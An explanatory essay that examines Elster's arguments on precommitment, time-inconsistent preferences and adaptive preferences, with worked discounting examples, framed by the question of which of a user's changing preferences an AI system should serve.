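# Is it irrational for preferences to change? Elster's argument, the replies, and what an AI system should optimise

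## Preferences, and what it means for them to change

A preference is a person's ranking of one alternative above another, such as tea above coffee or a career in medicine above one in law. Preferences change, as when people lose their taste for sweets, come to care about politics, or tire of a city they once loved. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether such a change can be irrational. Some think a rational person settles what she wants and carries it through, so that wavering is a defect. Others think that rationality concerns only how well people pursue what they want, and that someone who comes to want something else has made no mistake.

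In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask what an AI system should aim at when its user's preferences change. Developers commonly train such systems to maximise a reward function, a numerical score of outcomes that they often estimate from human judgements, and they treat this function as fixed. But suppose a user, Alice, has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food. It is unclear which instruction the assistant should follow.

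One response is to assume that Alice has a single "true" reward function and to correct for the shifts in her requests, just as one would allow for a weak chess player's blunders rather than conclude that he wants to lose. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone can do this in practice. They add in a footnote that having changing preferences may arguably be irrational in itself, citing Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), but say that this is "somewhat contested", citing Donald Bruckner's "In Defense of Adaptive Preferences" (2009). They don't describe either argument in the footnote.

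If changing one's preferences is irrational, a designer has some excuse for treating one of Alice's two requests as an error. If it isn't, both requests express what a reasonable person wanted at the time, and the designer has to choose between them on other grounds.

### Preference and utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "agent A prefers X to Y". It is subjective because it belongs to somebody, and comparative because it concerns two things. Wanting a holiday is a preference in this sense only if you want it more than something else, such as a new kitchen.

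Theorists usually require a person's preferences to fit together in certain ways. Nobody can strictly prefer X to Y and also Y to X; most writers take that to be part of what "prefer" means. Two further requirements are more controversial. Transitivity requires that someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. Completeness requires that, for any two alternatives, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. When a ranking meets these conditions (and, if there are infinitely many alternatives, some technical ones), a utility function U can represent it by giving each alternative a number, so that U(X) is greater than U(Y) exactly when the person prefers X to Y.

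For choices under uncertainty the numbers have to carry more than an order, since it matters how much better one outcome is than another. Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s, showed how to recover such strengths from a person's preferences among gambles. The expected utility of an action is then the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

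EU(action) = Σ P(state) × U(outcome of the action in that state)

A rational agent, on this theory, picks the action with the highest expected utility.

All these conditions apply to a ranking held at one time. A woman who on Monday prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X has an inconsistent ranking. If she instead prefers X to Y on Monday and Y to X on Friday, she has had two rankings, and each may meet all the conditions. To fault her for the change, a critic needs a further requirement about how her rankings at different times should relate.

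The best-known candidate is a ban on time inconsistency, which means making a plan and later preferring to abandon it without having learnt anything new. For example, a man resolves on Sunday to skip dessert on Friday, but when the dessert trolley is beside him on Friday, he would rather have some. The psychiatrist George Ainslie points out that expected utility theory assumes an agent who can step back from the moment and form a preference that holds at all times unless new information arrives. Ainslie himself thinks people discount the future hyperbolically, so a reward becomes sharply more attractive as it gets close, and their preferences are therefore specific to the moment. On this view, the man may have liked dessert just as much on Sunday, and want it more on Friday only because it is closer.

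### Changed beliefs and changed wants

Some preferences change because the person's beliefs do, and these cases puzzle nobody. A small calculation shows how they differ from the rest.

Suppose a woman is deciding whether to apply to a university. She puts the value of making the effort and getting in at 20, the value of making the effort and failing at −10, and the value of not applying at 0. She thinks her chance of admission is 0.4. The expected utility of applying is

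0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × (−10) = 8 − 6 = 2

and since 2 is more than 0, she prefers to apply.

Suppose she then hears that the university has cut its intake, and lowers her estimate of her chance of getting in to 0.2. The expected utility of applying becomes 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × (−10) = −4, so she now prefers not to apply, although she wants a place as much as before. This is a derived preference change, which is a change in preference that comes only from a change in beliefs.

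Her enthusiasm might instead fade while her chance stays at 0.4, so that getting in is worth 10 to her rather than 20. The sum is then 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−10) = −2, so again she does not apply. If no new information explains the fading, this is a fundamental preference change, a change in what she wants for its own sake.

In both cases, an onlooker sees a woman who was going to apply and then did not. The difference shows only when the odds change again. While admission is worth 20 to her, she will apply whenever her chance is better than one in three; if it is worth 10, she needs a chance better than one in two. If she learns that her true chance is 0.45, she applies after all in the first case, where admission is still worth 20 (expected utility 3.5), but not in the second, where it is now worth 10 (expected utility −1). So one rough test for a derived change is to correct the belief and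 see whether the old preference returns.

The test is only rough. Her enthusiasm may have faded because she read that graduates earn less than she had supposed. The change would then be derived, but the single number for "getting in" is too coarse to show it. Information can also change people's preferences without giving them a reason to change. A sociable man who learns of a friend's death may lose his pleasure in parties for years. The news caused the change, but he learned nothing about parties from it, so the change is fundamental.

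People who build formal models disagree about how much room to leave for fundamental change. Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues, in *Preference Change*, observe that most models of rational action let preferences change only when beliefs do. They think this is too narrow, because preferences can also change when someone becomes aware of a possibility they had never considered, or when nobody can specify or measure a change in belief. Their own rules for updating preferences keep the ranking consistent and alter as little of it as possible. These rules govern how the rest of a ranking should adjust once part of it has changed, but leave open whether the first change was reasonable.

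### Where changes come from

Loewenstein and Adler note in *A Bias in the Prediction of Tastes* that the standard economic theory of the consumer assumes fixed tastes, although it is uncontroversial that tastes change over time. These changes have various causes, and a verdict that looks right for one cause can look absurd for another.

Learning is the obvious source of derived change. Satiation and habit both depend on what a person has already consumed. *Predicting Utility Under Satiation and Habituation* gives an example of satiation in which a rich dinner appeals less after a heavy lunch. The effect wears off over hours for meals and perhaps over a year or more for trips to Hawaii. Habit has the opposite effect, making further consumption matter more. Economists call such changes endogenous, meaning that the person's own earlier choices or circumstances caused them.

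Preferences also change with the body, slowly as people grow up and grow old, and within hours, as when blood sugar falls and food becomes more attractive. Other people influence them too, and the models that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys include parental influence and imitation. Carroll and colleagues would add AI systems, since a program that selects what someone watches may alter what that person likes watching. Finally, the available options can shape a preference, which is then called adaptive. La Fontaine's fox has such a preference when he cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are unripe.

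These are not always clearly changes of preference. Someone who wanted breakfast at eight and, having eaten it, does not want it at nine could be said to have had one steady preference, for breakfast when hungry. Carroll and colleagues lean towards treating satiation and belief change this way, but they point out that the methods developers use to estimate a reward function do not separate satiation and belief change from preferences proper. The methods pick up whatever affects a person's judgement at the time, including hunger, mood and error.

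Different causes can also produce the same behaviour. In *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, an assessment of Elster's work, Mongin (1991) discusses a farmer who has worked in the city and goes back to the countryside out of nostalgia. He may be returning because he has now tried both lives and knows which is better for him, or because the countryside was a habit he could not break. Most people would think better of his preference in the first case.

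### Three questions

Arguments about changing preferences tend to run together three questions that can have different answers.

Whether a change of preference was irrational, in the sense that something went wrong in the passage from the old preference to the new, is a separate question from whether the resulting preference is irrational. Suppose a man wakes from an operation with a new passion for gardening. Nothing he thought or learnt led him to it, so no reasoning supports the change, but there is nothing wrong with liking gardening. The opposite is also possible. If an eccentric offered a poor woman a fortune to acquire a craving for chalk, and some safe drug would produce it, she might have excellent reason to take the drug, even though the craving would still be odd.

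The last question is whether it is irrational to ignore a foreseen change in preferences when choosing in advance. In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen asked people to choose between healthy and unhealthy snacks to eat later, and found that their appetite when choosing had a significant effect on what they picked. Read and van Leeuwen assume that when a decision has delayed consequences, the relevant preferences are those the person will have when the consequences arrive. By that standard the participants chose badly, although getting hungry in the afternoon is not irrational. But they may have failed to predict their later appetite, which is different from foreseeing it clearly and ignoring it.

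The standard is debatable. By this standard, the assistant should act on the preferences Alice has later and order the fast food. But she had foreseen that her preferences would change, and she gave her first instruction to stop the assistant from acting on the new ones.

The two works in the footnote seem to address partly different questions, so they are not simply opposed. Carroll and colleagues cite Elster for the claim that having changing preferences is irrational, which is about change. Bruckner's article defends adaptive preferences, which is at least partly about whether a preference is sound once someone has it. One could agree with the article that a preference is none the worse for having adapted to circumstances, and still think that people who keep changing their minds are failing in some way.

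### Thin and broad rationality

The answers also depend on how much one takes rationality to require. In *Rationality*, the opening chapter of his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*, Elster distinguishes a thin theory from a broad one. The thin theory requires only consistency. A person's beliefs must not contradict one another, her desires must be consistent among themselves, and her action must fit the beliefs and desires that are her reasons for it. The theory sets no conditions on where those beliefs and desires came from or whether they are any good. A man who ranks his collection of bus tickets above the company of his children, and arranges his life accordingly, counts as rational under the thin theory.

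The broad theory also applies to the beliefs and desires themselves. In Mongin's account, it requires sound judgement in beliefs and autonomy in desires, which means roughly that the desires must be the person's own and must not have arisen in the wrong way. Elster wanted this to stop short of a complete theory of truth and goodness. A belief can be rational but false if the evidence was misleading. Mongin quotes Elster as saying that, for desires, "the requirement of consistency is too weak, that of ethical goodness too strong". Autonomy is meant to lie between the two, but it is hard to define, and Mongin complains that Elster never does so rigorously.

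Mongin observes that the thin theory can cope with preferences that vary over time, because one can apply it separately to each set of preferences, checking Monday's ranking and then Friday's. He argues that only the broad theory can analyse the variation itself. The thin theory's usual vocabulary does suggest, however, that preferences should not depend on which options are open, so a preference for X over Y should not reverse merely because Z has become possible. Some adaptive preferences break that rule, but a person whose tastes drift while her options stay the same breaks no rule of the thin theory.

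Anyone who calls such a drift irrational must therefore either defend a requirement that preferences be consistent over time, or appeal to a broad theory and say what is wrong with how the new preference came about. It is not obvious in advance which of these Elster had in mind in 1979. The distinction between thin and broad theories is central to his 1983 book, and Mongin finds the 1979 book less careful about it. In one passage, the earlier book plainly equates rational action with optimisation, meaning choosing whatever is best by one's preferences. This leaves open which preferences count when they change.

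## Elster in 1979: Ulysses, broken plans and changing tastes

In Homer's *Odyssey*, the goddess Circe warns Ulysses that his ship will pass the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. Ulysses wants to hear the song and survive. He plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and tells them to tighten the ropes if he begs them to let him go. When he hears the song, he begs to be released, and the crew tighten the ropes as he told them to.

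The Norwegian philosopher and social scientist Jon Elster built part II of *Ulysses and the Sirens*, pages 36 to 111, around this story. On page 36 he says that Ulysses was not fully rational, because a fully rational creature would not have needed ropes. But Ulysses was not at the mercy of his changing desires either, since he achieved indirectly what a rational person would have achieved directly. Elster calls this condition imperfect rationality. *The Odyssey of Jon Elster* (2014) gives the usual summary, in which the imperfectly rational person binds himself because he predicts his own weakness of will.

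Elster argues here that someone who foresees wanting to undo what she now wants has a problem that a fully rational agent would not have, not that changing one's preferences is irrational as such. On page 36 he faults Ulysses for needing ropes, which Ulysses needs because he foresees a desire that he does not want to act on. Someone who drifts from jazz to opera, and has no wish to stop herself, does not need ropes. Part II also treats abandoned plans and tastes shaped by past consumption as separate problems, in its fifth and sixth sections. Mongin writes that Elster differs from ordinary economists partly because he emphasises how pervasive preference changes are (pages 6 and 7 of Mongin's article). So the footnote by Carroll and colleagues, which cites the book for the view that having changing preferences is irrational, attributes too broad a claim to it.

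### Plans that come apart

The fifth section of part II concerns time inconsistency, which the economist Robert Strotz had analysed in 1955. Strotz, who opened his article with Homer's lines about the mast, asked when a person who makes the best plan for her whole future will still want to follow it later, if she has learnt nothing new in between. He answered that this depends on how she discounts, meaning how much less she values a reward the further off it is.

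Write D(t) for the fraction of its value that a reward keeps when it is t days away, so that D(0) = 1. Suppose she must choose between a reward that is s days away and another that comes k days after it. How the two compare depends on the ratio D(s + k) / D(s). As the days pass, s shrinks while k stays the same. If her ranking is never to flip merely because time has passed, whatever the sizes of the rewards, the ratio must be the same for every s. Putting s = 0 shows that the ratio must equal D(k), which gives

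D(s + k) = D(s) × D(k)

The only discount functions that fall steadily and satisfy this are exponential ones, D(t) = δᵗ, with δ between 0 and 1. Each extra day of delay then reduces a reward's value by the same percentage. This result assumes that the discount depends on how far away a reward is, not on the calendar date. Ainslie notes in *"Eyes Open" Self Control* that Strotz did not commit to a particular alternative, but pointed out that every non-exponential function produces preferences that are inconsistent over time.

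A woman can choose between 50 on day 10 and 100 on day 13. If her δ is 0.9, the two are worth 17.4 and 25.4 to her on day 0, and 50 and 72.9 on day 10. The larger reward is worth more by the same proportion on both days, so she plans to wait and does. A more impatient woman, with δ = 0.75, values them at 2.8 and 2.4 on day 0, and at 50 and 42.2 on day 10. She plans to take the 50 and does. She may be unwise, but she is consistent, and Strotz's result is no objection to impatience itself.

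Suppose instead that value = amount / (1 + days of delay). This is a hyperbolic discount function, the shape Ainslie thinks people's discounting has.

| Day of judging | Value of 50 on day 10 | Value of 100 on day 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 / 11 = 4.5 | 100 / 14 = 7.1 |
| 8 | 50 / 3 = 16.7 | 100 / 6 = 16.7 |
| 10 | 50 / 1 = 50 | 100 / 4 = 25 |

Until day 8 she prefers to wait for the 100. After day 8 she prefers the 50, and on day 10 she prefers it by two to one. Gul and Pesendorfer describe the same pattern in the typical experiment, where subjects who choose in advance pick the larger, later reward, and those who choose when the smaller one is available immediately take it.

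The woman in the table uses the same formula throughout. She likes money no more on day 10 than on day 0, and only her position in time changes. Yet her ranking of the two rewards reverses, and she abandons her plan without any new information. This kind of reversal is therefore different from a change in what she wants for its own sake. Gul and Pesendorfer's model also allows for self-control. A person in their model may be tempted by the 50 and still wait, and she may pay to remove the temptation because resisting it is unpleasant. If so, paying for a commitment doesn't prove that she expects to give in.

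How she responds to the reversal depends on whether she foresees it. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, a more recent treatment of Strotz's problem, uses the now standard terms: she is "naive" if she doesn't foresee it and "sophisticated" if she does. Suppose that on day 0 someone offers her 6 immediately if she gives up both later rewards. If she is naive, she expects to wait for the 100, which is worth 7.1 to her on day 0, so she refuses the 6. On day 10 she takes the 50, which was worth only 4.5 to her on day 0. If she is sophisticated, she knows that she will take the 50 on day 10, so she compares 6 with 4.5 and accepts.

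She misses out on the 100, which she could have had by waiting. But suppose she can pay 1 on day 0 for a lock that leaves the 100 as her only option. The lock is then worth 7.1 − 1 = 6.1 to her, more than either the 6 or the 4.5, so she buys it. By doing so she precommits, which means that she limits her later options so that she cannot undo her plan. People did this long before there was a theory of it. Ainslie mentions the economist Alfred Marshall's observation that the poor bought coal and alcohol in small amounts, although keeping a larger stock at home would have been cheaper.

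### Why a rational person would use ropes

In *Rational Self-Commitment*, Verbeek (2007) considers whether a resolution is enough, using the example of a Ulysses who works in an office and has to pass a bar called the Sirens on his way home to Penelope and dinner. He prefers to go home, but his friends are in the bar and will call out to him.

If he will still prefer home when they call, he has no difficulty. If he will go in against his better judgement, he suffers from weakness of will, which philosophers usually regard as a lapse of reason. Verbeek considers a different case, in which Ulysses remains clear-headed but his preference changes. When his friends call, he will genuinely prefer a few beers to dinner and a good night's sleep. The orthodox theory of rational choice then implies that he should go in, because that satisfies the strongest preference he has when he acts.

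Verbeek reports on page 151 that Elster thinks a rational agent should treat this foreseen change in the same way as foreseen weakness of will. Elster's reason is that he takes a person to prefer x to y if and only if she would choose x when offered the two, so nobody can choose against the preference she has at the time. A resolution that Ulysses makes on the office steps will therefore be useless once he would rather have beer, and he needs to arrange things so that he can't get it.

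On Elster's definition, as Verbeek gives it, someone commits herself when what she does now removes at least one of her later options and adds none. Binding herself must also be easier and less burdensome than taking the desired action later would be without it. The office worker meets this definition if he goes home by another street, and so does the lock on the 100. Read strictly, though, the definition excludes a fine. If the woman in the table agrees on day 0 to forfeit 30 should she take the 50, she replaces "50" with "50 less a fine of 30", which is a new option. The fine would still work, because on day 10 the smaller reward would be worth only 20 to her, while waiting would be worth 25.

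Binding also differs from preventing the change. In *On Anger*, Seneca says that Julius Caesar found letters men had written to his enemy Pompey and burned them because he preferred not to risk becoming angry. Seneca also mentions people who cannot hold their wine and tell their servants to take them away from the party. The drinkers expect their wishes to change and arrange for someone to overrule them, whereas Caesar kept his from changing. Homer's story includes both methods, since Ulysses has himself bound, while the wax in his crew's ears keeps them from ever wanting what he wants.

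Verbeek writes that, on Elster's theory, rational agents must sometimes protect themselves against their own future rationality. This can sound paradoxical, but the paradox disappears once we specify when each choice is rational. Before the ship reaches the Sirens, Ulysses most wants to hear the song and live, and being tied up is the best available way to do both. This is ordinary means–end reasoning that takes into account how he expects to behave later. He need not think that he will be reasoning badly when he is at the mast.

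Verbeek's own objection is that on Elster's account the decision to go home contributes nothing, because the detour alone keeps Ulysses out of the bar. We ordinarily think that having decided to go home is part of what makes it right to walk past the bar. The philosopher Scott Shapiro has tried to explain this by saying that a genuine decision removes the other option, so Ulysses can no longer enter once he has decided. Verbeek replies that deciding would then cure weakness of will, and that Shapiro explains why Ulysses cannot go in rather than why he should not. He prefers the philosopher Michael Bratman's idea that people need plans because they have limited time and limited powers of reasoning, and that a plan helps only if they hold off reconsidering it until they have new information. To accept this, Verbeek has to reject Elster's definition of preference. He treats preferences as comparative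 judgements of value, which a person can have without acting on them.

Elster recognised that sticking to a course can be sensible even when nothing binds you to it. Mongin reports that in the fourth section of part II, Elster works through three readings of Descartes's rule that once he had settled on an opinion, even a doubtful one, he would follow it as constantly as if it were certain. Descartes gives the example of a traveller lost in a forest, who does better to walk straight on, even in a badly chosen direction, than to keep turning, because he will at least come out somewhere. But this advice depends on turning making it harder to get out, and it doesn't settle whether a traveller who reaches a clearing and likes it there should walk on.

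### Tastes that depend on what came before

The sixth section of part II deals with endogenous preference change, in which a person's own earlier consumption alters her tastes. In a model the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker published in 1971, what a person wants in one period depends on what she consumed in the period before. Her "preferences" can therefore mean either her short-run preferences, given her recent consumption, or the tastes she will settle into if prices and income stay constant.

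Suppose a woman spends 100 a month on concerts and restaurants, and each month she wants to spend 20 plus 0.6 times what she spent on concerts the month before on concerts. If she spent 20 last month, she now wants to spend 32. Next month she wants to spend 39.2, then 43.5, then 46.1. The increases get smaller, and she settles at 50, since 20 + 0.6 × 50 = 50. Someone who looked only at her first month would badly underestimate how much she cares for music.

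Von Weizsäcker proposed deriving a lasting standard of welfare from such paths. A series of steps is an improvement sequence if the person prefers each new situation to the one before it, judging by her tastes when she takes the step. If such a sequence leads from x to y, y counts as better than x in the long run. Our concert-goer might refuse to jump from 20 to 50 in one month but still get there by steps she welcomes.

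This is attractive because it lets economists talk about people's welfare without pretending that their tastes stay fixed. It also invites a charge of paternalism. If y is better for her in the long run, a government might feel entitled to move her straight to y over her protests, on the ground that she will thank it later. She may well thank it, but her approval would come from tastes that the move itself produced, and the same could be true after a thoroughly bad move. It is also unclear why her later tastes should count for more than the ones she started with. She might have refused the first step if she had known where the path led, so consenting to each step does not amount to consenting to the whole path.

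A different pattern of taste shows how much can go wrong. A man has some bread and wine, and always prefers more of whichever he currently has less of, whatever happens to the amount of the other. Someone offers him a series of trades.

| Bread | Wine | What he wants more of |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 3/2 | bread |
| 3/4 | 1/2 | wine |
| 1/4 | 3/4 | bread |
| 3/8 | 1/4 | wine |
| 1/8 | 3/8 | bread |

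He takes every exchange gladly. At the start he is short of bread, and the first exchange raises his bread from 1/2 to 3/4. That leaves him short of wine, and the next raises his wine from 1/2 to 3/4. But every two exchanges halve his stock of both goods. After four he has a quarter of what he began with, and after twenty he has less than a thousandth. He prefers every step when he takes it, and the steps lead towards nothing. (The money pump, a related argument about people who trade themselves into a certain loss, usually relies on cash payments.)

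The concert-goer's tastes change too, but she comes to no harm. The man differs from her in that he regrets each exchange as soon as he has made it. With 3/4 of bread and 1/2 of wine, he would willingly go back to 1/2 and 3/2, because that has more wine. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, von Weizsäcker (2013) calls preferences adaptive if, whenever a person prefers a new situation to her present one, she still prefers it with the tastes it gives her. This is a more technical use of the word than the one Elster made familiar with the fox and the grapes. Von Weizsäcker's theorem is that if preferences are adaptive and meet some further conditions, such as continuity and always wanting more of something, improvement sequences never run in a circle. One can then assign each situation x a fixed number V(x), such that V(y) is greater than V(x) when an improvement sequence leads from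 x to y. The bread-and-wine man has no such V, because it would have to rise when he makes an exchange and rise again when he reverses it.

Part I of the book describes natural selection, which behaves a little like him. Elster pictures it as a "locally maximizing machine" that receives small random mutations and accepts any that raise an organism's reproductive capacity. Each accepted mutation changes which further mutations would benefit the organism, so the machine's criteria shift with every acceptance (page 6). The machine cannot wait, in Elster's sense of refusing a favourable step in order to take a more favourable one later (page 9). He thinks that humans can, and that this distinguishes them from natural selection.

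The likeness is imperfect. In a constant environment, evolution keeps increasing a single measure, reproductive capacity, and stops when no small change would increase it further. The man has no single measure, so nothing stops him. But unlike the machine, he can look at the whole table before he starts. If he cares about what he will be left with, and not only about the next exchange, he will refuse the first one. His changing tastes therefore ruin him only if he also fails to look ahead. If he looks ahead but doubts that he will hold out when the next offer comes, he is in Ulysses' position and needs to bind himself in advance.

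### Which Ulysses to trust

Ulysses orders his crew to keep him tied up, and later orders them to let him go. In *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay that shares its title with Elster's later book, Pelc (2026) says he often asks his graduate students how the crew know which Ulysses to trust. The answer seems easy in Homer's story. Circe has told Ulysses what happens to those who stop to listen to the Sirens, so he will die if the crew let him go, and he will soon be glad if they refuse.

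The question is much harder when nobody's life is at stake. As a boy, the economist Thomas Schelling saw a film about the polar explorer Admiral Byrd, who had toughened himself as a child by going out in his shirtsleeves, and resolved to sleep with one blanket too few. As Schelling (1980) describes it, a warm boy made that decision, and a different boy woke up shivering in the night, cursed him, and swore to put the blanket back. At the next bedtime he was the warm boy again. Neither boy was confused, and the warm boy got his way because he was the one awake when the blankets were within reach.

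In *Ethics, Law, and Self-Command*, Schelling defines the cases that interest him without siding with either the earlier or the later preference. In each case, a person's preferences about a decisive act differ at the time from those he had in advance, so he would have chosen differently if he could have settled the matter earlier. Schelling's examples include spending binges, stage fright, staying awake and going off a high board. It is easy to side with the earlier preference about the binge, but harder with the high board, because the boy on the ground may not have known what it would be like up there.

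Economists also disagree about this. Those who study present bias, the overweighting of whatever is immediate, generally treat the earlier, longer-term preference as the true one. Those who study projection bias, in which people wrongly assume they will go on feeling as they do now, favour the later preference, as Read and van Leeuwen do in their study of snack choices. Both groups may be studying the same change in the same person.

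Verbeek argues that Ulysses may give priority to his present preference if he has reason to distrust his later judgement of what the options are worth. The risk of a last-minute mistake is enough. Verbeek contrasts him with Mark, an eleven-year-old who finds girls "yucky" but can see from slightly older boys that his preferences will change. It would be absurd for Mark to take steps now to keep himself away from girls at sixteen. Verbeek explains that Mark expects a real change in what is good for him and has no reason to distrust his later judgement.

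Few people would disagree about Mark. But the test presupposes that judgements about what is good for someone can be better or worse, independently of what he prefers at the time. The thin theory of rationality, which requires only consistency, provides no standard for such judgements. The earlier and the later Ulysses may each have consistent preferences, and under the thin theory the earlier one's only advantage is that he acts first. Elster's argument about ropes explains how Ulysses can get his way against his later preferences, and why trying to is sensible given his present ones. Showing that he ought to get his way requires a broad theory, because one has to say what is wrong with the later preferences or with how they came about.

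### What Elster revised

Political writers have long used the image of self-binding, since a constitution can look like a society tying itself to the mast. Spinoza compared kings to Ulysses because they instruct their judges to disobey even a royal command if it breaks established law. Elster adopted this view of constitutions in 1979 but largely abandons it in the preface to *Ulysses Unbound* (2000). There he quotes the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, who said that in politics people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others. Elster finds this too stark, but closer to the truth than the idea that constitution-making is essentially self-binding. He adds that even Ulysses constrained others as well as himself, since he "also put wax in the ears of the rowers".

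The correction matters because the case for tying Ulysses up depends on his having asked for it. A king who tells his judges to ignore his unlawful commands has also asked to be bound. But a majority that writes its policy into a constitution also binds its opponents and people not yet born, and it cannot justify binding them by pointing to a weakness it foresees in itself.

In the later book, Elster still defends precommitment for individuals, but he treats passion, hyperbolic discounting and a foreseen change of preference as separate reasons for it. A man who locks up his whisky against a craving, or a woman who puts her savings where she cannot touch them for a year, may expect to value the same things throughout. A novice who takes irrevocable vows because he expects his faith to cool is guarding against a lasting change in what he wants. Without the vows, he might have changed and had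 no complaint about it.

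## Elster in 1983: the fox, the grapes and adaptive preferences

Ulysses rearranged his options to suit his preference. *Sour Grapes* (Elster, 1983) takes up the reverse case, in which a person's options shape what he prefers. The book is partly a correction, as Elster says in the preface that he had earlier been too enthusiastic about the idea that people can choose their own characters.

A slightly different version of the chapter about the fox first appeared as an essay in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, edited by Sen and Williams (1982). The chapter criticises utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the most welfare, and in particular the kind that equates welfare with people getting what they want. Suppose a utilitarian of this kind is deciding who should have the grapes. The fox thinks they are sour, so he loses nothing if they go to somebody else. But he thinks so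 only because he is convinced that he can't have them. Since his exclusion produced his preference, it would be odd to use the preference to justify excluding him.

### Behind the fox's back

In the fable, the fox's change of preference is derived from a false belief that the grapes are sour, and it would probably vanish if he tasted one. The philosopher Richard Holton, who wrote a preface for the 2016 edition of *Sour Grapes*, points out that the fable is therefore a slightly inaccurate illustration of Elster's subject. Elster is interested in the case where the fox keeps a correct opinion of the grapes but stops wanting them, and so makes no mistake about them.

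Elster distinguishes wishful thinking, adaptive preferences and character planning with the example of a man who misses a promotion. If the man tells himself that his superiors fear his ability, he misperceives his situation, which is wishful thinking. If he decides that the top job isn't worth having, he has adapted his preference. If he reorganises his life to enjoy the leisure that a humbler job leaves him, he is engaged in character planning, or deliberately shaping his own future preferences.

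Elster argues that people adapt their preferences because they find it hard to live with wanting many things they cannot have. He borrows the psychologist Leon Festinger's idea of a drive to reduce cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their attitudes clash with each other or with their situation. This drive leads people to think less of whatever is out of reach. They don't choose the change or notice it, and Elster describes it as taking place "behind my back".

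Elster accepts that every desire has causes, including the autonomous desires his broad theory of rationality requires. But in a passage quoted in Brian Barry's 1983 review for the *London Review of Books*, he says that some desires are irrational because they have "the wrong sort of causal history". The fox's new preference is one of them. Because it is not autonomous, the fox's contentment is weak evidence that anyone has treated him well.

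### Changes that resemble the fox's

A Stoic who trains himself to want only what he can get may end up as content as the fox. Unlike the fox, he notices that he is frustrated, understands why, and acts on a second-order preference (a preference about which preferences to have). Elster thinks the two processes sometimes lead to different results. In a disappointing marriage, a man may dwell on the faults of the wise and beautiful women who turned him down, or he may learn to appreciate the woman who accepted him. Adaptation usually makes people think less of what they can't have, whereas someone who deliberately shapes his preferences tries to find more good in what he has. Adaptation also tends to overshoot, leaving people meeker than their circumstances require.

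Mongin notes that ordinary utility theory has trouble expressing this contrast, because its scale has no absolute zero. Suppose the husband values the life he missed at 10 and the life he has at 4. He can close the gap by lowering the 10 to 4 or by raising the 4 to 10, and if the numbers only compare options, the result is the same. Elster needs them to measure how satisfied the man is, so that he is better off with both lives at 10 than with both at 4.

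Learning is harder to tell apart from adaptation. A farm labourer who dislikes the idea of the city moves there for work and comes to prefer it. He may have discovered what city life is like, or he may have resigned himself to it. Elster suggests asking what would happen if he moved back. If he came to prefer the country again just by living there, his preferences were only following his situation, but if he had learnt something, the move by itself would not undo it. Elster admits that the test is imperfect, since addictions can also be irreversible. He has no objection to learning, and thinks the preferences of people who have tried both lives should carry more weight. But he thinks this can be taken too far, because children brought up in the countryside every other year would have less character, even though they would make a better-informed choice between the two lives.

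Precommitment also leaves people wanting nothing beyond the options they have, but in this case the preference causes the restriction. Some couples marry to make it harder to leave each other on a whim. Others refuse to marry because they want to be sure they aren't staying in love merely for lack of an alternative. Elster doubts that anyone can have both assurances. A couple who marry as a precaution may find, years later, that they love each other partly because leaving has become difficult.

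Elster follows the historian Paul Veyne in doubting that rulers can deliberately make their subjects content. On his account, subjects adapt because they would find constant frustration unbearable, and the benefit to their rulers is a side effect. The political theorist Steven Lukes, by contrast, suggested that the supreme exercise of power may be to make people want what you want them to want. Where one person does deliberately engineer another's wants, Elster condemns it outright as a violation of autonomy.

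Some people want things because they are out of reach. Elster calls these preferences counteradaptive. His example is a man who would rather be in London whenever he is in Paris, and in Paris whenever he is in London. Mongin objects that this man can leave either city when he likes, so his preference depends on where he is, not on what he can have. A better example is the greener grass on the far side of a fence. According to Elster, people who lose counteradaptive preferences gain both autonomy and welfare, while people who lose adaptive preferences may gain autonomy but become less happy, which is the problem for utilitarians.

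### Tests for an autonomous want

Elster says he cannot define an autonomous want. He can list many ways a want can fail to be autonomous, but he doesn't claim that a want free of all these faults is autonomous. He offers partial tests instead.

One test is freedom to do otherwise. If a woman wants to go to church, is free to go or stay away, and knows this, then her wish is not an adaptation to a lack of alternatives, though it may have some other disreputable cause. The fox fails this test because he wants to leave the grapes alone and is not free to do otherwise. But failing it doesn't show that his preference is adaptive, since he may have disliked grapes all along.

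Elster also finds some evidence in unsatisfied wants. People who want many things they cannot have evidently don't usually adjust their wants to what is available, so it is easier to believe them when they say they like what they have. If a prisoner complains bitterly about the food and the locked gate but is fond of the library, he probably does like the library. Conversely, Elster is suspicious when a person's favourite among her available options is also what she would choose out of everything imaginable, especially if she has few options.

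Even then her preferences may be autonomous, because she may have shaped them deliberately. For this case Elster tentatively proposes a formal condition. Let S₁ and S₂ be two sets of available options. Write x P₁ y if the person strictly prefers x to y when her options are S₁, and x P₂ y if she does so when they are S₂. Then there should be no x and y, among all the alternatives, available or not, for which

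x P₁ y and y P₂ x

A strict preference may become indifference, and indifference may become a preference, but no strict preference may be reversed. If the fox preferred raspberries to strawberries, he should not start preferring strawberries when he gives up on the grapes, because losing the grapes gives him no reason to.

Elster gives the example of a man who, while free, would most like to be a free civilian, then a prisoner in a concentration camp, then a guard there. Once he is in the camp, he can only be a prisoner or a guard, and he would now most like to be a guard, then a free civilian, then a prisoner. In both situations he can have his favourite option, so we learn nothing from his contentment. But being a guard has moved from last to first, which violates the condition. If he had instead become indifferent between freedom and imprisonment, and still ranked both above being a guard,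 Elster would credit him with truly Stoic self-mastery.

The condition gives worse results on some of Elster's other cases. The labourer who learns that he likes the city violates it because he has reversed a strict preference, although Elster approves of the change. We therefore have to rule out learning as the cause before applying the condition. The condition is also too lenient, since a fox who used to long for grapes and becomes merely indifferent to them satisfies it, even if the same blind drive caused the change.

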